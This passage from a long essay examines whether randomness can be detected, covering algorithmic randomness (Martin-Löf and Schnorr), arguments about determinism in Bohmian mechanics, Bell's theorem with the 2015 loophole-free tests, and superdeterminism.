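This must happen for large n, because |n| grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

We can still be practically certain that a sequence is complex when the system cannot prove it. If we toss a fair coin 1,000,100 times, the probability that the result has a complexity of a million or less is below one in 10²⁹. But this calculation assumes that the coin is fair and its tosses are independent, so we cannot use it to test either assumption.

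### What a battery of tests can find

In practice, people use statistical tests to look for patterns. Each test checks for a feature that fair tosses rarely have. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, and the chance that it is off by 300 or more is about two in a billion. A record with 5,300 heads is therefore strong evidence against a fair coin. The record 010101… passes this test of counting heads but fails one that counts pairs, because 00 and 11 never occur. Engineers use batteries of such tests to check random number generators.

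For any battery of randomness tests, some patterned string will pass every test. A program can go through the strings of a million digits in numerical order, run the battery on each, and print the first string that passes. If the battery's code takes 100,000 bits, the printed string has a complexity of little more than 100,000 bits, far below a million. If a test that rejects this string is added to the battery, the program will print a different string that passes the new test too.

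How strongly a pass supports randomness depends on the alternative. Suppose a fair coin passes a battery of tests 99 per cent of the time and a faulty generator passes it once in a thousand times. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 990 to 1 in favour of the coin. But if the cipher machine with the sealed secret number passes as often as the coin does, the ratio is 1. Passing a battery is therefore good evidence against the patterns it was built to catch, but it doesn't show that there are no others.

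### Randomness in endless sequences

Finite strings don't divide sharply into random and patterned, because changing one digit alters a string's complexity by only a few bits. Mathematicians can draw a sharp line for infinite strings, and most now use the definition that the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966.

If a random sequence could have no feature that a fair coin has probability zero of producing, no infinite sequence would be random, because each has the feature of being exactly that sequence. Martin-Löf considered only features that an algorithm can test for. In one of his tests, an algorithm produces a list of finite strings for each whole number n. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence starting with a string on the nth list must be at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it starts with a string on the nth list.

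For example, in a test of whether every second digit is 0, the nth list contains every opening of 2n digits with that pattern. A fair coin produces an opening on this list with probability exactly 1/2ⁿ. The only sequences that fail the test are those in which the pattern continues forever.

A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it passes every test of this kind. Each test excludes a set of sequences with probability zero. There are no more tests than programs, so we can number them, and together they also exclude a set with probability zero. A fair coin tossed forever therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1.

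Two other definitions pick out exactly the same sequences. Under one, no program can shorten any opening stretch of the sequence, however long, by more than some fixed number of bits. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) credits Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr with proving that this is equivalent to passing the tests. Under the other, no betting strategy of a suitable algorithmic kind can turn a finite stake into unlimited wealth. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), theorems about what happens "with probability one" also hold for every Martin-Löf random sequence.

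Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf had allowed too many tests. An algorithm may keep adding openings to a list forever, and there may be no way to calculate their total probability, even though it stays below the limit. Schnorr allowed only tests for which a program can calculate this total as accurately as desired. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that only then can we grasp the property being tested for.

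*Schnorr randomness* requires passing fewer tests, so every Martin-Löf random sequence is also Schnorr random, but some Schnorr random sequences are not Martin-Löf random. We can call these "gap sequences". A fair coin has probability zero of producing one. *On Instability of the Ergodic Limit Theorems with Respect to Small Violations* (2011) observes that Schnorr's tests can express the great majority of the laws of probability, including the law of large numbers. A gap sequence therefore still obeys those laws, and its share of heads approaches one half.

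### A law that would look random forever

Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, use gap sequences to argue that we may never have evidence of genuine randomness. They imagine a physicist measuring the spins of an endless series of identically prepared particles. Quantum mechanics gives each of the two possible results a probability of one half. Under a rival law, the results would almost always form a gap sequence. They would then not be independent random events, since such events would almost never form one.

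No algorithm can distinguish gap sequences, which are Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random, from Martin-Löf random ones. Suppose an algorithm reads the digits of any Schnorr random sequence and outputs "yes" exactly when the sequence is Martin-Löf random. Given a Martin-Löf random sequence, it must output "yes" after reading finitely many digits, say 5,000. Putting those 5,000 digits in front of a gap sequence produces another gap sequence, because changing or adding finitely many digits at the start doesn't affect either kind of randomness. The algorithm reads the same 5,000 digits and wrongly outputs "yes" again.

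Barrett and Huttegger argue that this goes beyond the ordinary problem of induction. Someone who assumes that the future will resemble the past can use the share of heads so far to estimate the long-run share. But every opening of a gap sequence is also the opening of some Martin-Löf random sequence, so they conclude that no opening is evidence for one law over the other. An observer limited to ordinary computation could then "never have any empirical evidence whatsoever" that quantum results are random.

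This conclusion is too strong. Every opening is possible under both laws, but it need not be equally probable under both. The rival law as stated does not specify probabilities for openings, so we need to add them. They cannot all match the fair coin's, because the probabilities of the openings determine the probability of every set of endless sequences that probability theory deals with. A law that matched the fair coin on every opening would therefore be the fair-coin law, and would almost never produce a gap sequence.

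Any complete version of the rival law must therefore give some openings a different probability from the one the coin gives. A standard theorem about likelihood ratios then implies that if the results come from a fair coin, the odds in favour of the coin will, with probability 1, grow without limit. An ideal reasoner would eventually become almost certain that any particular version of the rival law was false.

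However, no human could calculate those odds. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities that the rival law gives to openings. Since the two laws disagree completely about which endless sequences to expect, the program could search for a list of openings that together have a probability above 99.9 per cent under the rival law and below 0.1 per cent for a fair coin. Repeating the search with ever stricter limits would produce a Schnorr test that the rival law's sequences almost always fail, so they would not be gap sequences, contrary to assumption. Barrett and Huttegger are therefore right that people with ordinary computers could not work out how strongly the results favour the coin, but it does not follow that the results are neutral.

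Even if a record of outcomes did not favour either the fair-coin law or the gap law over the other, it could still support randomness against other rivals. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent credence to the fair-coin law, 9 per cent to various laws with simple patterns, and 1 per cent to the gap law. If a long record rules out the simple patterns and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, their credence in genuine randomness rises to 98.9 per cent.

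This person gave the gap law a prior above zero. Barrett and Huttegger think a good reasoner must do so, because no evidence can raise a credence of zero. But nobody can give every possibility a positive credence, because there are too many endless sequences. Each one has probability zero if the coin is fair.

Some reasonable people are also committed to giving the gap law no credence. Credences are *exchangeable* if they do not depend on the order of the results, so that 0010 is as probable as 0100. Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem which implies that anyone who has exchangeable credences about an endless run, and is sure that the long-run share of heads is one half, must use the fair coin's probabilities, and so must give all the gap sequences together probability zero. Identical preparation of the particles is a good reason to have exchangeable credences, although a believer in the gap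 law would say that the order matters in a way nobody can detect.

A tiny positive credence in the gap law seems more sensible than zero, because the assumption that order is irrelevant could be wrong. It should be tiny because the gap law, like the law that things vanish beyond the cosmic horizon, adds a condition that does not help anyone predict what they will see. Barrett and Huttegger themselves see no reason to think that nature works this way.

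### Unpredictable for whom?

The philosopher Antony Eagle defines randomness in a way that lets people have ordinary evidence of it. As Barrett and Huttegger explain his 2005 account, an event is random for a predictor using a particular theory if the predictor's evidence about the present does not change the probability that the theory gives the event. The cipher machine's next digit is random for a customer who knows only the published rule, but not for the person who chose the secret number. Physicists have repeatedly failed to predict quantum results better than the standard probabilities allow, which is substantial evidence that those results are random for them.

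Barrett and Huttegger object that standard quantum mechanics describes what happens during a measurement, not what physicists can predict. Eagle's definition suits statisticians and code-makers, who need to know what a particular opponent can predict. It does not help with determinism, because a result fixed by the past can still count as random for everyone alive.

### Could a deterministic theory produce a random record?

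Landsman argues that if someone somehow knew that an endless record was Martin-Löf random, this would rule out any theory that deserves to be called deterministic. He means theories with hidden variables, which are quantities absent from standard quantum theory that would fix the outcome of a measurement. One of his targets is Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have exact positions and a wave guides their motion.

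Such a theory contains a function g that turns the hidden value λ into an outcome, 0 or 1. Predicting a whole run also requires a function h that gives the hidden value in each experiment. The nth outcome is then

x(n) = g(h(n))

If the theory supplies both functions, it describes the entire record. A second theorem of Chaitin's implies that a formal system can prove the values of only finitely many digits of a Martin-Löf random sequence, so the record cannot be random in this sense. This conflicts with the Born rule, which assigns probabilities to outcomes in quantum mechanics. For a repeated fair quantum coin toss, the Born rule implies that the record is Martin-Löf random with probability 1.

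Landsman argues that if the theory does not supply h, something outside the theory has to choose the hidden values at random. He thinks such a theory only moves the randomness from the measurement to the hidden values. By the same reasoning, he concludes that no ordinary coin is perfectly fair unless quantum events play a part in tossing it.

A deterministic theory does not have to supply its own starting state. Newton's laws do not specify where the planets started, and nobody thinks this makes them indeterministic. Under the doubling map, the record of lefts and rights copies the binary digits of the starting number. If those digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence, the record is random too, even though the starting number and the map determine every entry. Landsman's theorem therefore shows that a deterministic law cannot produce a random record from a starting state that the theory itself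 specifies, but not that more than one future is possible.

Supporters of Bohmian mechanics make a similar reply, attributing the randomness of measurement results to random initial conditions. In *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic*, Landsman (2022) rejects this. He says that the universe had only one initial state, and that his opponents treat it both as fixed and as drawn from a probability distribution. He adds that a fixed state followed by deterministic motion cannot be the source of randomness in the results. The doubling map is a counterexample, since a single fixed number can have Martin-Löf random digits whether or not it was drawn from a probability distribution. But Landsman is right that his opponents should say what it means for a single initial state to be random.

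The physicist İnanç Şahin (2021) also objects, in *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability*, that an algorithm we could never discover might be producing the results. No algorithm, known or unknown, can produce a Martin-Löf random sequence, but the results might only look like one. Şahin adds that if time is finite, all the quantum coin tosses that ever happen make up a finite string, and for every finite string there is a program that prints it. Like Russell's polynomials, such a program makes the outcomes deterministic only in a very weak sense. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, notes that the program will generally be about as long as the data and will not predict what happens next.

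Landsman argues that the theories he rejects conflict with quantum mechanics, but he concedes that experiments could hardly refute them. A refutation would require identifying actual records as random, and Chaitin's theorem prevents this for all but finitely many strings. He therefore describes the theories as condemned to a "zombie-like existence". His argument also depends on the Born rule being exactly true, yet he expects the rule to be an approximation that emerges from some deeper theory. In his 2022 paper he allows that this theory may well be deterministic.

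### Randomness at the start, as a law

Two papers from 2026 precisely define a sense in which the initial state could be random. *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026) keeps the deterministic equations of Bohmian mechanics and adds a law that the particles' initial arrangement is Martin-Löf random. The Born rule does not treat all arrangements as equally probable, so the law uses a version of Martin-Löf's tests with probabilities from the Born rule instead of a fair coin.

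In Bohmian mechanics, a particle's position inside its wave can determine the result of a spin measurement. In a symmetrical set-up, a particle that starts in the top half of the wave goes up, and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. If the particles in an endless row follow a Martin-Löf random sequence, each starting in the top half if its digit is 1 and in the bottom half if it is 0, the measurement results reproduce that sequence. The share of "up" results is then certain to approach one half, which is stronger than approaching it with probability 1.

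The general theorem covers any series of measurements that an algorithm can specify, in a suitable technical sense. If the initial arrangement is Martin-Löf random, so is the sequence of results, relative to their quantum mechanical probabilities. The restriction to algorithms is necessary because an adversary who knew every particle's exact position could set the direction of each measurement so that the result was always "up". The same three philosophers discuss this case in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026). They reply that no procedure an experimenter could write down would do this, because the positions contain no pattern that an algorithm could exploit. They leave open when this randomness carries over to smaller systems within the universe.

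The new law limits which initial states are possible, and the equations then fix everything else without any chance process. The theory is therefore deterministic by the usual definition, yet its results pass all of Martin-Löf's tests for randomness. Landsman could still object that the theory does not specify which random state the universe started in, but a deterministic theory need not do so.

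Physicists cannot distinguish this theory from genuine chance by looking for patterns in experimental results, because any finite record, even a million zeros, can be the start of a Martin-Löf random sequence. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025) likewise points out that laws of this kind exclude some infinite histories but allow every finite one. By de Finetti's theorem, someone who accepts the theory and has exchangeable credences about a series of measurements will also give each result the standard quantum probability. The likelihood ratio between the theory and genuine chance is then 1 for any record that physicists can collect in such experiments.

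Even an endless record would not always settle the matter. *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws* (Barrett and Chen, 2023) considers laws that apply a randomness requirement directly to what happens in the world. If the only law governing a coin is that its results form a Martin-Löf random sequence, both heads and tails remain possible after any finite number of tosses, so the law is indeterministic. A second theory combines the doubling map with a law that its starting number has Martin-Löf random digits. This theory is deterministic, but it allows exactly the same endless records as the first. An immortal observer with unlimited computing power who saw every result but never the starting number could not tell which theory was true.

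### What a search can rule out

People can still learn a lot by looking for patterns. There are about two trillion programs of up to 40 bits, and a million computers could run each of them for one second in less than a month. If none of the programs printed a given record, the search would rule out every pattern that such a short program could produce within a second. Anyone who had thought such a pattern likely should then become more confident in the alternatives, including chance.

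The search would not rule out longer programs, or short ones that need more than a second. More computers and more time could rule out more patterns, even large classes of them, but by Chaitin's theorem no amount of either would lead to a proof that a long record has no pattern at all. Since a deterministic world could also produce a record with no pattern, the irregularity of a single record is weak evidence of chance. Experimenters can learn more by changing what they measure and comparing the results.

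## What quantum experiments have and have not settled

Most people who believe in chance do so because of quantum mechanics. The theory gives only probabilities for when a radium atom will decay or which way a particle will go, and nobody has found a way to make better predictions. In 1926 Max Born, who proposed the Born rule, wrote that he was inclined to give up determinism in the atomic world. In the same paper, which Landsman quotes, he also asked whether physicists might later discover properties inside atoms that fix each result, though he knew of no experimental sign of them.

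A deterministic process can produce the same frequencies as the Born rule, so the rule's success does not show that there are no such properties. For decades many physicists thought that the mathematician John von Neumann had ruled out hidden variables with a 1932 proof. The proof assumed that hidden values add up as averages do. This assumption fails for spin, a property of particles for which every measurement gives +1 or −1. Spin along a diagonal equals the vertical spin plus the horizontal spin, divided by √2. If the hidden values of the vertical and horizontal spins are each +1 or −1, the assumption makes the diagonal spin 0, √2 or −√2, which no measurement ever gives. Landsman considers von Neumann's theorem correct and interesting, but it does not exclude hidden variables that break the assumption.

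### Where three readings put the randomness

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, a wave whose squared height at each place gives the probability of finding the particle there. The wave changes according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic. If an electron meets a barrier that lets half of its wave through and reflects the other half, the equation fixes both halves exactly, but detectors on the two sides always find one whole electron on one side. The three best-known interpretations of the theory explain this differently.

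On the textbook reading, the wave *collapses* when someone measures it. One half vanishes, the other becomes the whole wave, and nothing beforehand fixes which half survives. The chance enters at the measurement, but the textbooks do not define a measurement precisely. (Some modified theories state exactly when collapse happens, and they make slightly different predictions that physicists can test.)

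Bohmian mechanics is a theory in which a wave guides particles. Louis de Broglie proposed it in 1927, and David Bohm worked it out in 1952. In this theory, an electron's exact starting position determines whether it passes a barrier, and the results look random because nobody knows that position.

Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation has neither collapse nor extra particle positions. Both halves of the wave continue, and each interacts with the detectors and whoever reads them. The world branches, and the observer sees the electron pass in one branch and bounce back in the other. The whole process is deterministic. According to Scientific American's *What Einstein Really Thought about Quantum Mechanics*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark attributes the apparent randomness to observers' inability to tell which branch they are in. Critics ask what a 90 per cent probability could mean if both results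 are certain to happen. Everett's supporters have several answers but disagree about which one works.

| Reading | Deterministic? | Source of the apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook collapse | No | Chance at the moment of measurement |
| Bohm | Yes | Unknown starting positions |
| Everett | Yes | Not knowing which branch one is in |

### How Bohm's theory gets the Born rule

Bohm's theory has to explain why particles with definite positions turn up with the frequencies that the Born rule gives. The explanation is short. For a particle moving along a line, write |ψ|² for the squared height of the wave. Schrödinger's equation implies that this quantity flows like a fluid, with none created or destroyed:

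∂|ψ|²/∂t = −∂j/∂x

Here j is the rate of flow at each point. Bohm's law gives a particle the velocity of the flow where it happens to be, v = j/|ψ|². Now imagine many runs of one experiment, with the particles spread over their possible positions with density ρ. As they move, their density changes by

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂x

If the particles start in the Born distribution, so that ρ equals |ψ|², then ρv equals j. The two densities therefore change at the same rate and stay equal at all later times.

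For particles moving along a line, this also shows which are reflected and which pass through. Their velocity depends only on where they are, so no particle overtakes another, and each keeps the same share of the wave on its left. Suppose the barrier reflects 60 per cent of the wave to the left and lets 40 per cent through to the right. A particle that starts with 30 per cent of the wave on its left also ends with 30 per cent there, so it must be in the reflected part. The same is true of every particle with less than 60 per cent on its left, and in the Born distribution 60 per cent of particles start in that region.

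The agreement extends to other measurements because every experiment ends with something in a particular position, such as a pointer on a dial or ink on a page. But the agreement depends on the starting distribution. If every particle began near the right-hand end of its wave, all of them would pass the barrier and the Born rule would fail. Bohm's theory therefore needs an assumption about starting states, just as the doubling map needed one to produce results like a coin's. One such assumption is the law of random initial positions in Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild's version of the theory.

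Under that assumption, Bohm's theory and the textbook theory predict the same probabilities for the results of ordinary laboratory experiments, so these experiments cannot show whether the electron's path was open or fixed.

### Einstein's question and Pauli's answer

In December 1926 Einstein wrote to Born that God does not play dice, a remark that has given him a reputation as a stubborn determinist. Don Howard, a historian interviewed by Scientific American, thinks Einstein was complaining specifically about collapse. If an electron's wave spreads over a wide region and the electron then turns up at one point, the rest of the wave must vanish at once, however far away it is. Einstein thought it more likely that the wave was an incomplete description of the electron. In May 1927 he presented his own hidden-variable theory in Berlin, but he withdrew it before publication.

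In 1935 he sharpened the argument with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. Bohm's later version uses a molecule that splits into two atoms, which fly off to two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob. The atoms are *entangled*, meaning they share a single wave function that does not divide into one for each. If Alice and Bob measure spin along the same direction, they always get opposite results. So once Alice has measured her atom, she can predict Bob's result with certainty. If nothing she does can affect his distant atom, his result must already have been fixed. She could have chosen any direction, so the results for every direction must have been fixed. The wave function does not contain them, so quantum mechanics is incomplete.

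This argument assumes *locality*, the principle that what happens in one place does not instantly affect what happens in another. It derives predetermined results from that principle rather than assuming determinism.

In a *Letter from Pauli to Born* (1953), the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli rejected Einstein's conclusion that quantum physics is incomplete. In another letter, in the *Pauli letter collection*, he told Born that Einstein's outlook was "realistic", not "deterministic" as Born believed. In 1954 he wrote to Born that racking one's brain over whether something exists when nobody can know anything about it is no better than asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle, a comparison he took from the physicist Otto Stern. He thought that Einstein's questions were ultimately always of this kind.

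Pauli had some reason to think so, because physicists then knew of no experiment whose result would depend on whether the outcomes of measuring Bob's atom were fixed beforehand.

### Bell's theorem

Ten years later the Northern Irish physicist John Bell found such an experiment. He knew that Bohm's theory worked, and that in it, what Alice does to her particle can instantly change how Bob's particle moves. In *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, Bell (1964) asked whether a hidden-variable theory could avoid this and still agree with quantum mechanics.

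Hidden variables can easily reproduce the quantum predictions for one particle, and Bell showed how. For two entangled particles, he described a local model that comes close. Each pair carries a hidden arrow that points in a random direction. Alice gets +1 if the arrow points less than 90 degrees away from the direction she measures, and −1 otherwise. Bob uses the same rule with the signs reversed. If they measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results, and if their directions are at right angles, their results are unrelated. Quantum mechanics makes the same predictions in both cases.

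The predictions differ at angles in between. Physicists compare them using the *correlation*, the average of Alice's result times Bob's, which runs from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always equal). When the two directions are 45 degrees apart, the hidden arrows give a correlation of −0.5, so the results are opposite 75 per cent of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts −0.707, or opposite results about 85 per cent of the time. Bell proved that no other local model could match the quantum predictions for every choice of directions.

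Few people noticed Bell's paper at first. The American Physical Society's *John Stewart Bell Quietly Rings in New Era of Quantum Theory* counts fewer than a dozen citations of it in the first six years. In *Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Experiments*, a talk given in Pisa, Bell (1976) praised "courageous experimenters" for putting philosophy to the test. In 2022 three physicists shared the Nobel Prize for such experiments.

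### Why local answers cannot add up to more than 2

Experimenters usually rely on a version of the theorem that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969, known as CHSH after their initials. In each trial, Alice and Bob each choose one of two measurements, labeled 0 and 1, and get a result of +1 or −1.

Suppose that each pair of particles carries predetermined answers to all four possible measurements. Call them A₀ and A₁ for Alice's particle and B₀ and B₁ for Bob's. For any one pair, consider the sum

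A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁)

If Bob's two answers are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Alice's answers are +1 or −1, so the sum is always 2 or −2.

Nobody can make all four measurements on one pair, but Alice and Bob can measure the four correlations on different pairs and combine them:

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁

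E₀₁, for example, is the correlation when Alice chooses 0 and Bob chooses 1. If they choose their settings without regard to the answers the particles carry, each group of pairs is a fair sample of all the pairs. S is then the average of a quantity that is always 2 or −2, so it must lie between −2 and 2. The derivation also assumes locality, because A₀ stands for the same answer whichever measurement Bob makes.

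Quantum mechanics predicts a correlation of −cos θ between entangled spins, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. Suppose Alice measures one spin at 0 or 90 degrees and Bob measures the other at 225 or 135 degrees.

| Alice | Bob | Angle between them | Correlation | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 | +0.707 |
| 0° | 135° | 135° | +0.707 | +0.707 |
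| 90° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 | +0.707 |
| 90° | 135° | 45° | −0.707 | +0.707 |

The total is 2√2, or about 2.83, the most that quantum mechanics allows. The model with hidden arrows gives 0.5 in each row, for a total of exactly 2.

The same test can be set up as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results agree, unless both choose setting 1, in which case they win if the results differ. Their share of wins is 1/2 + S/8. They can therefore win at most 75 per cent of rounds using local answers fixed in advance, and about 85 per cent using quantum particles.

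### The tests of 2015

Experiments from the 1970s onwards agreed with quantum mechanics, but each left some way for a local theory to explain the results. If the two measurements were too close together, a signal could pass from one to the other. If the detectors missed many particles, the ones they caught might not be typical. In 2015 three groups each dealt with both problems in a single experiment.

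Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, used single electrons trapped in diamond chips at two laboratories in Delft, 1,280 metres apart. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. Each laboratory picked a setting at random and finished its measurement within that time, so neither could learn the other's setting before it finished measuring.

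To entangle the electrons, the group had each one emit a photon towards a third laboratory between the other two. About once in 160 million tries, a particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons were entangled. The group counted every trial with this pattern, so it did not have to assume that the particles it detected were typical. In 220 hours it collected 245 trials and found S = 2.42, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

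The electrons won 196 of the game's 245 rounds. Under any local theory, the expected number of wins is at most about 184. Hensen and colleagues calculate that the probability of a result at least this good under any local theory is at most 3.9 per cent, even if the devices' behaviour can depend on earlier rounds. This is modest evidence by itself. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports a second run of the same set-up, and notes that two groups working with photons had published violations of Bell's inequality less than three months after the first.

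Photons easily get lost, so those groups used an inequality that counts a missed photon as a result. Alice's detector has settings a and a′, and Bob's has b and b′. The inequality compares the counts of four outcomes: both detectors fire under a and b, only Alice's fires under a and b′, only Bob's fires under a′ and b, and both fire under a′ and b′. If a pair's predetermined answers would produce the first outcome, they would also produce at least one of the others: the second if Bob's detector would not fire under b′, the third if Alice's would not fire under a′, and the fourth if both would fire under a′ and b′. So if all four combinations of settings are used equally often, the first outcome can make up at most half of the total count, apart from statistical fluctuations.

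Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, ran this test in Boulder, Colorado. Local realism is the view that particles carry local, predetermined answers. In about 177 million trials over half an hour, they counted 12,127 scoring events, of which 6,378 (52.6 per cent) came from the first combination. The probability of such an excess under local realism is at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ if the settings could be predicted slightly better than chance. To make the settings harder to predict, the group combined two physical random number generators with bits taken from films (including *Back to the Future*), television shows and the digits of π.

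For *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015) placed two measuring stations 58 metres apart in the sub-basement of Vienna's Hofburg palace. They took data for just under an hour, at a million laser pulses per second. They calculated that if local realism were true, the probability of their result would be at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. They add that, with a probability this small, an ordinary mistake in the experiment is a greater worry than a statistical fluke.

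### What has to go

These results conflict with any theory in which the hidden state and the settings determine each outcome (determinism), neither outcome depends on the distant setting (locality), and the settings are independent of the hidden state. The Born rule predicts these results, so it and the three assumptions cannot all be true.

| Claim given up | Example |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Textbook collapse |
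| Locality | Bohm's theory |
| Independence of the settings | Superdeterminism |
| The Born rule | Bell's suggestion that it might fail when settings change quickly |

In 1964, Bell raised the possibility that the quantum predictions hold only when experimenters fix their settings early enough for the instruments to exchange signals. The 2015 tests left no time for such signals, and their results still violated Bell's bound. The Born rule may still fail somewhere else, but that would not explain these results.

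Giving up determinism does not by itself allow S to pass 2. Suppose each particle's answer is random, with probabilities that depend only on the hidden state and the local setting. Random answers of this kind are averages over predetermined ones, so the same limit applies. A chance theory, like a deterministic one, therefore needs a link between the two ends that the particles' shared past does not explain.

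Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, distinguishes two such links. Given the hidden state, the result at one end may depend on either the setting or the result at the other end. Textbook collapse needs only a dependence on the result. Alice cannot choose her result, so she cannot use this link to send Bob a message. In a deterministic theory, the hidden state and the settings already fix both results, so the dependence must be on the distant setting. Bell concluded that such an influence must be instantaneous and so conflicts with relativity, in which distant events have no single order in time. In Bohm's theory, nobody can use the influence to send messages either, as long as the particles follow the Born distribution. But the theory still seems to need a preferred order of distant events.

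Everett's interpretation avoids the choice because it rejects the argument's assumption that each measurement has just one result. Theories in which causes can work backwards in time also avoid the choice.

The tests can still change a reasonable person's credence in determinism. Suppose someone who is sure that the settings are independent starts with these credences:

| Type of theory | Before the tests | After the tests |
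|---|---|---|
| Local and deterministic | 25% | 0% |
| Nonlocal and deterministic | 15% | 23% |
| Local with chance | 10% | 0% |
| Nonlocal with chance | 50% | 77% |

This person's credence in determinism falls from 40 to 23 per cent. For someone who started with 10, 30, 25 and 35 per cent, it rises from 40 to 46. The experiments are therefore evidence about bare determinism for anyone whose credences are spread unevenly over local theories, though they do not favour the same side for everyone. This means we can no longer say, as Pauli did, that Einstein's question lies wholly beyond experiment.

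### Superdeterminism

Anyone who wants to keep both determinism and locality can deny that the measurement settings are independent of the particles' hidden states, a position called *superdeterminism*. Vervoort, who argued that all probabilities come from deterministic processes, defends it for this reason.

Only a slight dependence between the hidden state and the settings is needed to reproduce the quantum result. The best sets of predetermined answers win the CHSH game with three of the four combinations of settings and lose with the fourth. If the settings are independent of the hidden state, the losing combination comes up in 25 per cent of rounds. If it came up in only 14.6 per cent, Alice and Bob would win 85.4 per cent of the time, as quantum mechanics predicts, without any influence between them. In this simple model, the hidden state and the settings share only about 0.046 bits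 of information per round. Kitajima uses a measure of this kind to describe a range of positions between full independence and full superdeterminism.

Ordinary determinism does not imply any such dependence. In Bohm's theory the past fixes both the particles' positions and the settings people choose, but the two are unrelated, much as the digits of π are unrelated to the winners of horse races. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) quotes Bell, who expected a serious deterministic theory to allow enough "pseudorandomness" for settings to be effectively free, but admitted that he had no theorem to prove it.

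Critics say that superdeterminism would undermine every experiment. *The Burden of Fundamentality* (Cafiero, Molinari and Hance, 2026) retells the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of this argument. When randomised trials show that smoke gives mice cancer, a defender of the tobacco industry replies that the random procedure must have kept putting the cancer-prone mice in the smoking group. Nobody would accept this reply, but it has the same form as the claim that random number generators in Delft kept matching their settings to the electrons.

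Waegell and McQueen call a theory superdeterministic if it implies that random sampling systematically fails to give representative samples. *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (Waegell, 2026) illustrates this with a pack of cards. If we tried to divide the pack at random and always got the red cards in one pile and the black cards in the other, we would see the pattern and stop trusting our method. In a superdeterministic theory, the pattern would be in properties we cannot see, so we would have no reason to suspect the method.

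Vervoort and Giacomo Andreoletti reply that the dependence involves only the deepest variables of physics, those of a final theory that would also describe the Big Bang. Experiments with mice and cigarettes would be unaffected. Waegell and McQueen agree that this position is consistent. The same coin tosses could assign patients fairly in a drug trial and be correlated with photons in a Bell test. But supporters still have to explain why the exception occurs in Bell tests and nowhere else.

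There have been some attempts to give superdeterminism a mechanism. In a model by Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky, every point of space contains a complete internal universe that follows Bohm's theory. All of these universes start in the same state, so each point already contains the information about which measurement settings people will choose anywhere. The model is local and reproduces the quantum predictions, though its inventors do not consider it a serious rival to the usual interpretations. Despite its name, superdeterminism does not strictly require determinism. Waegell and McQueen describe versions that involve chance, in which everyone has had an extraordinary run of luck in Bell tests.

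They call the programme "pre-scientific" and see no conclusive reason to abandon it. Cafiero and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the reply about a final theory protects superdeterminism from criticism by assuming that it is fundamental, which a theory ought to demonstrate. They therefore consider the position closer to metaphysics than to science. Kitajima finds that superdeterminism currently does worse than the more usual view, that the settings are independent, on three accounts of what makes a theory good, including its ability to guide new research.

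Superdeterminism could still be true despite the tobacco objection, since a dependence could exist in one place and not another. But the idea is worth little without a law specifying where the dependence occurs and how strong it is. If the settings may depend on the hidden states in any way, S could have any value from −4 to 4. Quantum mechanics predicted a limit of 2.83, and Bohm's theory gets the same limit from the wave and the starting distribution. A superdeterminist who only adjusts the dependence until it gives 2.83 has copied the answer, like a determinist who writes a coin's results into its hidden state.

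### Settings from distant starlight

Experimenters cannot rule out every dependence, but they can limit when it could have begun. Hensen and colleagues exclude theories in which something fixed the settings no more than 690 nanoseconds before the equipment recorded them. Giustina and colleagues mention a proposal to push this limit back by billions of years by using light from distant sources to determine the settings.

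Dominik Rauch and colleagues carried out such a test in 2018 using light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. The colour of each arriving photon determined the next setting, and the entangled particles still violated the bound. If the colours did not change on the way, any local process that correlated the settings with the particles must have started before the nearer quasar emitted its light, about 7.8 billion years ago.

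The quasar results should reduce anyone's credence in a dependence that arises inside the laboratory or within the recent history of the Earth, much as a failed search counts against Watkins's mermaid. But they don't count against a theory in which the Big Bang fixed the quasars' light and the particles together, because such a theory gives the results the same probabilities as quantum mechanics does. Using older light cannot change that, because everything we can see shares that beginning.

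### Turning a little randomness into more

No test of a single record can distinguish chance from a good cipher machine, but a Bell test compares two records. If two cipher machines cannot communicate and their secret numbers are independent of the settings, they can never produce an S above 2, however good their ciphers are.

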